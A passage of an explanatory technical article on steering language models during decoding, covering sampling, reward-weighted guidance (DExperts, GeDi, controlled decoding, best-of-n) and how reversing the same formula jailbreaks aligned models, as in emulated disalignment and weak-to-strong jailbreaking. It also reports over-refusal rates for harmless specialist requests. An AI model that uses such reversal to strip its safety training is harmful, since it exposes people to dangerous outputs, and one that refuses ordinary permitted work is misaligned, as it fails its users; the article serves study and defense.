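# Steering Language Models During Generation: The Same Methods for Attack and Defense

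## What does it mean to steer a model while it is writing?

A large language model writes by repeating one calculation, which takes in all the text so far and produces the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Steering the model during generation means changing that calculation partway through, or choosing among its results, to control what kind of text the model produces. For example, steering can make the output simpler, more polite or less toxic, or make the model more or less likely to answer a dangerous question. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

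Developers steer models to keep them safe, while attackers do it to get answers that safety training would otherwise prevent. Both groups use the same few techniques because of how a model produces each word.

### One token, from text to text

Software first cuts the input into *tokens*, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to a vector twice. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, then a small neural network processes the result and adds its output. The resulting vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last of these to compute its *logits*, which are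 raw scores for how well each token in the vocabulary would fit next.

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities that add up to one. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, write it as

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The weather today is": *sunny* with a logit of 2, *cold* with 1 and *purple* with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

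*Decoding* is the step from these probabilities to an actual token. The simplest rule, greedy search, always takes the most likely one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that such rules tend to produce repetitive text, and that greedy search can miss a good continuation that begins with a less likely word. Most systems therefore draw a token at random, under a few *sampling settings*. Temperature is a constant that divides all the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises *sunny* to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are more spread out. In the weather example, setting either k to 2 or p to 0.9 removes *purple*, and the other two tokens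 share the whole probability.

The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Steering the choice of one token therefore also changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

### Three places to intervene

The earliest place to intervene is in the model's activations. Anyone with access to them can add a vector at a chosen layer, or remove a component, and the remaining layers then compute from the altered values. Arditi and colleagues used this method, called activation steering, to turn refusals off and on in 13 chat models.

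One can also steer a model later, between the logits and softmax. Adding 2 to the logit of *purple* raises its probability from 9% to 42% without changing anything inside the model. An and colleagues used token counts to find which tokens are typical of, say, elementary-level prose. At each step, they added a fixed bonus to the logits of those tokens that the model already ranked among its likely candidates. They then had the Llama 3.1 8B model rewrite texts for one of three reading levels. A second language model recognized the intended level in 84.5% of the results, compared with 37.1% when a prompt alone asked for it. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the team used a version of Llama that was not trained to follow instructions. Accuracy also fell when they raised the bonus beyond a certain size. Guided decoding, in the narrower sense, bases its additions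 on the scores of other models.

Another way to steer a model is to choose among its outputs without changing its computation. In best-of-N sampling, one of the techniques that *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) compares, the model writes N responses and a scoring rule keeps the one closest to the goal. Classifier-guided sampling extends the idea to unfinished text, using a classifier to favor some beginnings over others. Selection can only pick from what the model produces. If one response in a thousand has the wanted property, a batch of ten will contain such a response about 1% of the time.

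### Why steering is neither prompting nor fine-tuning

Two older ways to change what a model writes are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare the model to a landscape that a ball rolls across. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the ball's starting point, and steering deflects the ball as it rolls. They reserve "steering" for changes to activations, whereas An and colleagues also use it for changes to logits. The wider sense suits a comparison of attack and defense because attackers and defenders both change activations and logits.

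Ostermann and colleagues stress that steering is easy to undo. An operator can apply it to one request and not the next, or vary its strength, whereas the effects of fine-tuning are hard to reverse. However, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that prompting beat activation steering overall in tests on three models. Activation steering matched or beat prompting only for the broadest kinds of instruction.

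A well-written prompt is often the better choice for ordinary purposes such as adjusting tone or style. It may not be enough to override what a model has learned to do, because a prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and a model with safety training will refuse some instructions however clear they are. Changing the logits or activations does not depend on the model's compliance in the same way.

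A provider can combine all these methods without users seeing them. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against people using it to build rival frontier models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original documentation, which named "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods and said that they would not be visible to users. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company replaced the hidden safeguard two days after the release with one that sends such requests to another of its models.

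### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A *base model* has been trained only to continue text, using a very large body of it. Developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an *aligned model*. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions. Anthropic describes the goal for Fable 5 as an assistant whose behavior matches the values in a written constitution.

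Refusal is the most visible result of this training, but refusals can also come from other safeguards that a provider puts around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two models have the same weights. Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter classifiers that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity.

A *jailbreak* is any method that makes an aligned model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under attack. The *judge* that decides what counts as an answer may be a person, a list of typical refusal phrases, or another language model.

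An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. The team looked at 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping.

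The number of tries matters as much. Most studies count a request as a success if any of several responses passes the judge. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, even though the attack is no better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from and the established one had only one. When they sampled one model 50 times per request with no jailbreak wording, at least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests.

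Using the same number of tries and the same judge does not make two attack rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and a judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The judge errs toward "harmful" on one system and toward "safe" on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Small gaps between published attack rates therefore deserve little weight.

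Any defense that pushes a model toward caution risks increasing *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal appears to be modest on everyday traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 ordinary chat prompts, and these rates include some prompts a model might rightly refuse.

Specialists can fare much worse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 leading models and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some prompts concern dangerous pathogens or toxins, so not all the refusals behind the top figure were mistakes. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests to Weidener and colleagues that they came more from the service around the model than from its weights. Filters of that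 kind are at least quick to adjust. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that made the system divert about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

### Four kinds of access

Whether someone can steer a model, and at which point, depends on which parts of it they can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access for outside testers into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (a limited view of internals, such as activations or token probabilities) and white-box (full access, including fine-tuning). It helps to split the grey-box category here, because token probabilities and activations allow different kinds of steering.

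| Kind of access | What the user can reach | Where the user can steer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and finished answers | The choice among whole answers |
| Text plus sampling controls or token probabilities | Settings such as temperature, or scores for the likeliest tokens | Also the choice of each token, within limits |
| Steering interface | Selected changes to activations, which the provider's computers carry out | Also the activations, as far as the interface allows |
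| Full weights | The whole model | Anywhere, and the weights themselves |

The first three kinds apply to *hosted models*, which run on their provider's computers and that users reach through an app or a programming interface (API). The publisher of an open-weight model gives everyone the full weights.

Access to only some of a model's token probabilities can be enough to steer it. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered a hosted version of GPT-3 away from toxic language using an API that disclosed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. With 25 continuations per prompt, steering reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation from about 52% to about 11%. Some providers still return top logits or probabilities, with different cut-offs, as *Diff Mining* (2026) notes, while others withhold them. Steering interfaces are more sensitive. Charnock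 and colleagues discuss "structured access", in which an API lets a tester use some internal tools without receiving the weights.

The developer of a hosted model can thus intervene at every point, but users can do so only where the service allows it. Once the weights are published, anyone can use the developer's techniques to intervene at every point, or delete any steering code that came with the model.

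Attackers and defenders can use the same steering methods, but other factors could still favor one side. The most obvious possible advantage is access, since a provider controls the computers that run its model. Mistakes also affect the two sides differently. A defender who steers too strongly annoys or obstructs harmless users on every request, while an attacker can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that worked. Determining whether the provider's control outweighs this difference requires evidence, starting with the formulas both sides share.

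## How do guided decoding and classifier-guided sampling work?

Guided decoding and classifier-guided sampling both raise the probability of text that scores well on some measure, such as a toxicity classifier or a model of human preferences. They also limit how far the output can drift from what the original model would have written, because a method that only maximized the score would soon produce high-scoring gibberish. One formula gives the best balance between scoring well and staying close to the original model, and most of the methods approximate it.

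### The common formula

Let y be a complete response to some prompt, p(y) the probability that the original model writes it, and r(y) a *reward*, a number that is higher for better responses. Let q(y) be the probability of y under steering. *KL divergence* measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The goal is to find the q that maximizes

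(average reward under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

where β is the price of moving away from the original model.

The solution takes three steps. First, put both terms under one sum:

Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y))]

Next, move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β):

−β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, q\*, and the expression becomes

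β log Z − β · KL(q‖q\*)

Only the second part depends on q, and it costs nothing exactly when q equals q\*. So the best steered distribution is

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The strength of the steering is 1/β. At strength 0 the model is unchanged, and at very high strength nearly all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward.

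Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually changes the model's weights to pursue the same objective. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) contrast such training with add-ons that apply the correction during generation. Training takes more compute at the start but little for each response, while an add-on increases the compute needed for every response.

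The formula also works for single tokens. Suppose an aligned model receives a request it should refuse, and its first token will be *Sorry*, *Sure* or *Well*, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A safety scorer gives these tokens factors of 4, 0.5 and 1, and the rewards are the logarithms of those factors: 1.39, −0.69 and 0. At strength 1, multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by their total, 1.3, gives new probabilities of about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, so *Sorry* replaces *Sure* as the most likely first token. At other strengths, the program raises each factor to the power of the strength before multiplying.

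| Strength | *Sorry* | *Sure* | *Well* | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

The last column is the quantity to maximize when β is 1, and it peaks at strength 1, which matches the derivation. Doubling the strength makes *Sorry* much more likely but nearly triples the divergence. The strength can also be negative, in which case the same scorer steers the model toward the outputs it was meant to discourage.

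Multiplication has the same limit as choosing among finished outputs: a response with a probability of zero keeps it, whatever its reward.

### A reward from two small models

The formula does not say where r comes from. In DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues also used on GPT-3, it comes from comparing two other language models. One, the *expert*, has had extra training on text with a wanted quality. The other, the *anti-expert*, has had extra training on text with the opposite quality. At every step all three models read the same text, and the program combines their logits:

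new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the model being steered, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. After softmax, this multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales the results. The reward of a token is therefore log(P⁺/P⁻), and α is the strength. With α = 1, a factor of 4 for *Sorry* would mean that the expert gives the word four times the probability the anti-expert does.

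For detoxification, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments to make both small models. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They steered GPT-2 Large with α set to 2 on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 short continuations of each. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%, as measured by Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer.

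Generating text with the nontoxic expert alone barely worked, as 46.4% of prompts still led to something toxic. The text was also less fluent, with a *perplexity* of 41, compared with 32 for DExperts and 25 for plain GPT-2. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The expert learned the general style of online comments along with their politeness. The anti-expert learned the same style, so it mostly cancels in the ratio, leaving the difference in toxicity.

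The small models can be much smaller than the model they steer. Versions built on the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity slightly more than the large versions did, but their text was somewhat less fluent. About 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough for the method to match the best competing one. All three models must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their logits token by token.

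Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the automated scorer did. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. Part of the difference may arise because the raters compared single pairs of continuations, while the automated measure used the most toxic of 25. Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so a method may lower the score partly by avoiding such mentions.

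### A reward from a classifier

A classifier can also supply the correction, by way of Bayes' rule. Let a be a quality such as "not toxic". Then

P(v given a) ∝ P(v) × P(a given the text so far plus v)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first term on the right is the language model's usual probability for token v. The second is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to have the quality if v comes next. This is the common formula again, with the logarithm of the classifier's estimate as the reward and a strength of 1.

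FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have a desired quality. The classifier must score each candidate token separately, so in practice it scores only those that the language model already ranks highly.

GeDi, from Krause and colleagues in 2020, bases its estimates on language models trained on labeled text. Suppose the nontoxic model gives some text a probability of 0.003 and the toxic model gives it 0.001. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the text is nontoxic is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.001), or 75%. A language model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one pass, so GeDi can score every candidate next token at once.

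GeDi and DExperts both compare how likely a token is in wanted and unwanted kinds of text. If a token is 3 times as likely in the wanted kind, DExperts multiplies its probability by 3. GeDi first turns the ratio into a probability, which can't exceed 1, so it multiplies by 0.75. Raising the ratio to 300 would make DExperts' factor a hundred times larger but raise GeDi's only to about 0.997. GeDi still gives very bad tokens a factor close to zero, so at equal strength it mainly suppresses bad tokens, while DExperts also strongly promotes good ones.

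In tests by Liu and colleagues, DExperts did better than GeDi on both toxicity and fluency. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran both methods on GPT-2 Large in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* and found that GeDi did better on toxicity.

| Method | Toxic rate, 2021 | Perplexity, 2021 | Toxic rate, 2026 | Perplexity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
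| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 25.0% | 7.5 |

The columns from the two years are not directly comparable. The 2026 test used prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, three continuations per prompt instead of 25, and a temperature of 0.1, which gives the most likely token nearly all the probability. The low temperature may explain much of the reversal. DExperts discards the tokens outside the original model's top-p set before applying its correction, to keep the small models from bringing back nonsense. If that set contains a single token, the correction has no effect, so a steering method that looks strong under one sampling setting can do almost nothing under another. Saglam and Kalogerias offer a similar explanation for the failure of another decoder in their test.

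### A reward for unfinished text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. *ARGS* (2024) uses such a model during decoding. For each candidate token, it adds the language model's score to the weighted reward for the text so far with that token appended.

Immune applies the same idea to jailbreaks. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, designed it for models that accept images as well as text, after finding that safety training alone left such models open to attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give its scoring rule as

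score(v) = log p(v) + λ · R(text so far, v)

where R is a safety reward that is lower for harmful continuations. Turning these scores back into probabilities gives p(v) exp(λR), so λ is the strength. A defender needs no list of forbidden words or known attacks, only a scorer that can recognize where a response is heading.

A reward model is usually trained on complete responses, but a decoder uses it to score unfinished texts, which can be hard to judge. For example, "People who believe this are" could end in an insult or in a plain fact. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network, called a prefix scorer, to predict the final reward from the beginning of a response. It estimates the *value* V of the unfinished text, which is the average reward if the original model were to write the rest. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), using the value of the text that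 ends in that token.

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" compares two ways to train the scorer. CD-FUDGE, named after the earlier FUDGE method, has the original model finish many responses and trains the scorer to predict the reward each one received. CD-Q trains the scorer so that the value of a text equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the model's probabilities for that token. At the end of a response, the value must equal the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from existing responses written by other models or people, and its predictions of response length were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

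A scorer trained with one language model can also guide another. Mudgal and colleagues trained theirs with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and attached it to larger versions without retraining, and it still performed about as well as their strongest alternative. Steering toward helpful and harmless answers had made the responses longer, so they added a second scorer during generation that penalized length. The responses returned to their normal length but lost some of the gain in quality. Training-based methods would have required another training run for each new balance between quality and length.

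Combining rewards requires choosing a weight for each. Instead of tuning the weights by hand, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average of a harm score below a limit. The solution is again a single reward, helpfulness minus a multiple of harm. The method estimates the right multiple from a small set of examples, which is easy because it is only one number. This approach solves the constrained problem for methods that score complete responses, but it is only a rule of thumb for methods that score tokens.

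### The cost of working token by token

The common formula is about complete responses, but a language model has to choose the first word before the rest exists. An exact rule for the next token does follow from the formula. Adding up q\* over all the responses that continue with token v gives

q\*(v) ∝ p(v) × (average of exp(r(y)/β))

where the average covers every response y that the original model might write after v. Computing it is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of just 20 tokens. Every practical method has to estimate the average or put something simpler in its place.

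Controlled Decoding uses a simpler quantity, the value, which is the average reward if the original model writes the rest. Its token rule takes the exponential of this average, whereas the exact rule averages the exponentials of the rewards. Suppose that one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both have a value of 0.5, so the token rule gives them the same factor. At a strength of 4, the exact rule gives the first a factor of e², or 7.4, and the second a factor of (e⁴ + 1)/2, or 27.8. The uncertain token's factor is almost four times as large because steering at later steps will reduce the chance of the bad ending from 50% to about 2%. The value leaves out this effect because it assumes no further steering. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) reduces this error by estimating the value with an already aligned model, whose continuations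 should be closer to those of a steered model.

Classifiers can avoid this approximation error when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response has some quality. At strength 1, the exact average is then the probability that the finished text will have that quality. FUDGE's classifier estimates this probability, so the method would have no approximation error if the classifier were perfect. This is not guaranteed at other strengths.

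A different problem with DExperts is that it rescales probabilities at each token, so it cannot go back and make a bad beginning less likely. Once the model has generated such a beginning, the small models can only favor the least bad next token. Applying the ratio to whole responses would avoid this, because a response that turned out badly would lose probability from its first word onward. DExperts still works well because toxic and nontoxic writers tend to differ early, in word choices that are harmless in themselves.

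Estimating the value also introduces errors. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often their two scorers matched people's choice of the better of two responses. Both did so about 63% of the time on new examples, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Using the scorers to steer every token toward helpful and harmless answers improved little on the other methods tested, but using them to rank longer stretches of text helped substantially.

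These methods also slow generation. A scorer that reads each candidate separately multiplies the computation needed for every token. A model like GeDi's or a well-designed prefix scorer can rate the whole vocabulary at once, but it still has to run alongside the main model at each step.

### Choosing among samples

Best-of-n sampling avoids unfinished text altogether, because it scores only complete responses. Nothing in this procedure refers to exponentials or KL divergence, yet it comes out close to the common formula. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that score lower than y. For y to win, the other n − 1 responses must all score lower, so when ties are rare the winner's distribution is

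n · p(y) · F(y)^(n−1)

This equals the original probability times the exponential of (n − 1) log F(y), where log F(y) is the reward and n − 1 is its strength. Best-of-n therefore weights a response by its rank among the alternatives rather than by its raw score.

Best-of-n sampling diverges from the original model by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Compute grows in proportion to n, but the divergence grows only with its logarithm, so best-of-n works well for slight steering and needs a very large amount of compute for strong steering. Mudgal and colleagues kept all comparisons below a divergence of 10, because beyond that steered models show clear signs of exploiting flaws in the reward.

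Best-of-n nonetheless works very well in practice. Neither version of Controlled Decoding matched it for helpful and harmless answers, and in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* it performed best among the methods that work during generation, coming close to direct training. This is probably because it scores only complete responses, which makes its judgments more accurate. That accuracy seems worth the loss of efficiency for a safety reward, where one misjudged sentence can matter.

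An intermediate version works in blocks. The model writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens, a prefix scorer picks the best one, and the process repeats from there. When Mudgal and colleagues steered toward longer responses, six candidates per block worked about as well as best-of-n with 50 complete responses. Users can also start reading after the first block. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse balance between quality and divergence, which fits the weak results for single tokens. With a preference-trained model, eight candidates did about as well as 32 had with the original model.

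Choosing one block and discarding the others is risky when the scorer is unreliable, since a good response with a slow start never gets finished. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, a much older technique from statistics, keeps several drafts alive. It runs as follows:

1. The model extends each of N drafts by a token or a block.
2. A scorer estimates each draft's prospects, and the draft receives a weight equal to its new estimate divided by its previous one.
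3. The program draws N drafts at random in proportion to the weights. Promising drafts may appear several times, and poor ones tend to drop out.
4. The process repeats until the drafts are complete, with the actual reward replacing the estimate in the last round.

Each weight divides by the previous estimate, so multiplying a draft's weights together cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves only the factor exp(r(y)/β) for the complete response. The distribution of drafts therefore approaches q\* as their number grows, even if the intermediate estimates are poor, though poor estimates waste drafts. Token-by-token guidance doesn't correct for poor estimates, so an error at one step stays in the text.

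The guarantee is weaker with few drafts. If one draft looks far better than the rest early on, its copies may replace all the others, leaving N drafts with the same beginning. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) reduce this risk in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* by training a network to estimate the exact average in the next-token formula. When the estimates are good, the weights stay nearly equal and the program discards few drafts.

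### Classifier guidance in image models

The term *classifier guidance* comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps until an image appears. At each step, a neural network estimates the gradient ∇ log p(x), which shows how to change the pixels of the noisy image x to make it more probable.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol added a classifier to steer this process toward a chosen kind of image, c, such as pictures of a certain dog breed. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns its product into a sum, and the part that does not depend on the image vanishes from the gradient. With a strength s, the guided direction is

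∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(c given x)

The first term points toward realistic images and the second toward images that the classifier recognizes as c. Following the sum amounts to sampling from p(x) times p(c given x)^s, which is the common formula with log p(c given x) as the reward. Higher values of s gave clearer examples of the category but less variety. The classifier had to learn from noisy images for the same reason that FUDGE's has to learn from unfinished sentences. The approximation also has the same weakness, because applying the power s at each noise level is not equivalent to applying it to the finished image.

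Ho and Salimans showed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that the separate classifier was unnecessary. At each step, one network makes two predictions, one with a description of the wanted image and one without. The program amplifies the difference between them, which replaces the classifier's gradient. DExperts uses the difference between two sets of logits in a similar way.

Safe Latent Diffusion turns this into a defense. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in the paper of that name, add a third prediction, based on a text that names unwanted content such as violence or nudity. In simplified form, the image then follows

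e₀ + g[(e₁ − e₀) − m(e₂ − e₀)]

where e₀ is the prediction without any text, e₁ the one for the user's prompt and e₂ the one for the unwanted content. The constant g sets the overall guidance strength. The multiplier m varies across the image. It is zero where the prompt's prediction is already far from the unwanted one, and larger where the two are close, so that harmless pictures change little. The correction can also begin a few steps late, after the overall composition has formed.

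The method requires no further training because the model has already learned what violent or sexual images look like. A model trained without such images could not be steered away from them this way, though it would also be less likely to generate them.

Text does not allow quite the same procedure, because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed by a small amount. Most methods for language therefore rate candidates instead of following a gradient. An early exception, PPLM, used a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's activations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it was so slow that they could run it on only a tenth of the prompts, and it left toxicity almost unchanged.

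Saglam and Kalogerias take gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Their method estimates which way to move these vectors by nudging them in random directions and checking how the toxicity score of the model's response changes, so it doesn't need access to the internal workings of the model or the scorer. In the 2026 comparison above, it reduced the toxic rate from 63.9% to 0.3%, with a perplexity of 5.5. This somewhat overstates its performance, because the method optimizes against the same scorer that measures the result, but it still did better than its rivals at similar fluency when a different scorer was used. It took up to nine seconds per prompt, while a decoder guided by a reward model took about one. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that moving the vectors the other way would make the text more toxic.

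## What happens when the same formula is run in reverse?

Making the strength negative turns a safety method into an attack. In the earlier example, *Sorry*, *Sure* and *Well* had probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a safety scorer gave them factors of 4, 0.5 and 1. At strength −1, the program divides by the factors instead of multiplying by them, which gives 0.05, 1.2 and 0.2. Dividing these by their total, 1.45, gives new probabilities of about 0.03 for *Sorry*, 0.83 for *Sure* and 0.14 for *Well*.

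The two directions are easiest to compare using *log-odds*, here the natural logarithm of the ratio of *Sorry*'s probability to *Sure*'s. Rescaling cancels out of this ratio, so one unit of strength always moves the log-odds by ln(4/0.5) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

| Strength | *Sorry* | *Sure* | *Well* | Log-odds of *Sorry* over *Sure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.14 | −3.18 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
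| 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The formula favors neither attackers nor defenders, but the model's initial odds can give one side an advantage. If safety training had made *Sorry* 99 times as likely as *Sure*, an attacker would need a strength of about −2.2 just to make them equally likely. A better scorer helps attackers as well as defenders, because each unit of strength moves the odds further in either direction.

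### A safety reward from two models

An attacker may not even need to build a scorer. The common formula, q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, describes the model that training on the reward r would ideally produce. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(q\*(y) / p(y)) + β log Z

Let p be a base model and q\* its aligned version. Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. The remaining term, the logarithm of the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's, therefore ranks those responses in the same order as the reward. Suppose safety training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers that of a harmful answer from 0.02 to 0.0001. The log-ratio is about 3.9 for the refusal and −5.3 for the harmful answer. A developer that publishes both language models therefore reveals much the same information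 as its reward model would, even if it keeps the reward model private.

Putting the log-ratio back into the common formula, with a strength s, gives

steered(y) ∝ base(y) × (aligned(y) / base(y))^s

A strength of 0 gives the base model, and a strength of 1 gives the aligned model. Strengths above 1 exaggerate the effects of safety training. Negative strengths reverse those effects, moving toward a model less safe than the base model, which has had no safety training.

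Real safety training doesn't match the formula exactly, so only an experiment can show whether the ratio measures safety. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computed the ratio for four pairs of open models, using pairs of better and worse responses to the same harmful requests. In all four, the ratio tended to be higher for the safe responses. But it also reflects everything else that training changed. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) listed the tokens that a base model favors more than its aligned version does, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

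Defenders use the ratio too. According to Zhou and colleagues, a team led by Eric Mitchell had already used the ratio between two small Llama models in 2023 to make a large base model behave more like an aligned one. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses the gap between two versions of the Qwen2.5 7B model to find 50 "safety tokens", then constrains those tokens when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) chooses tokens for safety training by a similar contrast. The tokens it first selected were mostly line breaks. Words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked highest only after steering kept the model refusing for longer.

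Bach and colleagues also used the ratio during generation, lowering the logits of tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favors them than the aligned model does. For those tokens, this amounts to a strength above 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of one attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores changed by at most one or two percentage points, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The method must run both models at every step, which its inventors considered too computationally demanding for wide use.

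Two published studies ran the formula in reverse. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered five open models with the difference between two smaller ones, one safe and one unsafe, and reported attack success rates of about 99% or more on two sets of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reversed the aligned-to-base ratio in four families of open models. This produced harmful responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as the base models did, and gave the highest rate of any method tested in 43 of 48 comparisons.

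In the first result, three of the five models already failed on at least two thirds of the requests in one set without steering. The two Llama 2 models show the effect of steering more clearly, because their failure rates rose from about 1% or less to about 99%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of models with different amounts of safety training. Up to a point, the safer the model was, the more harmful its reversed version was. This pattern did not hold for the models with the heaviest safety training, whose reversed versions tended to write answers too short to do much harm. This was a controlled experiment with a reward model as the judge, so it shows that safety training can backfire in this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

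Both attacks need the probability of every token at every step, and the models must share a vocabulary. Anyone who downloads an aligned open-weight model and its base version meets both requirements. Neither team tested hosted models, whose providers can withhold token probabilities.

### Most of the difference is in the first few tokens

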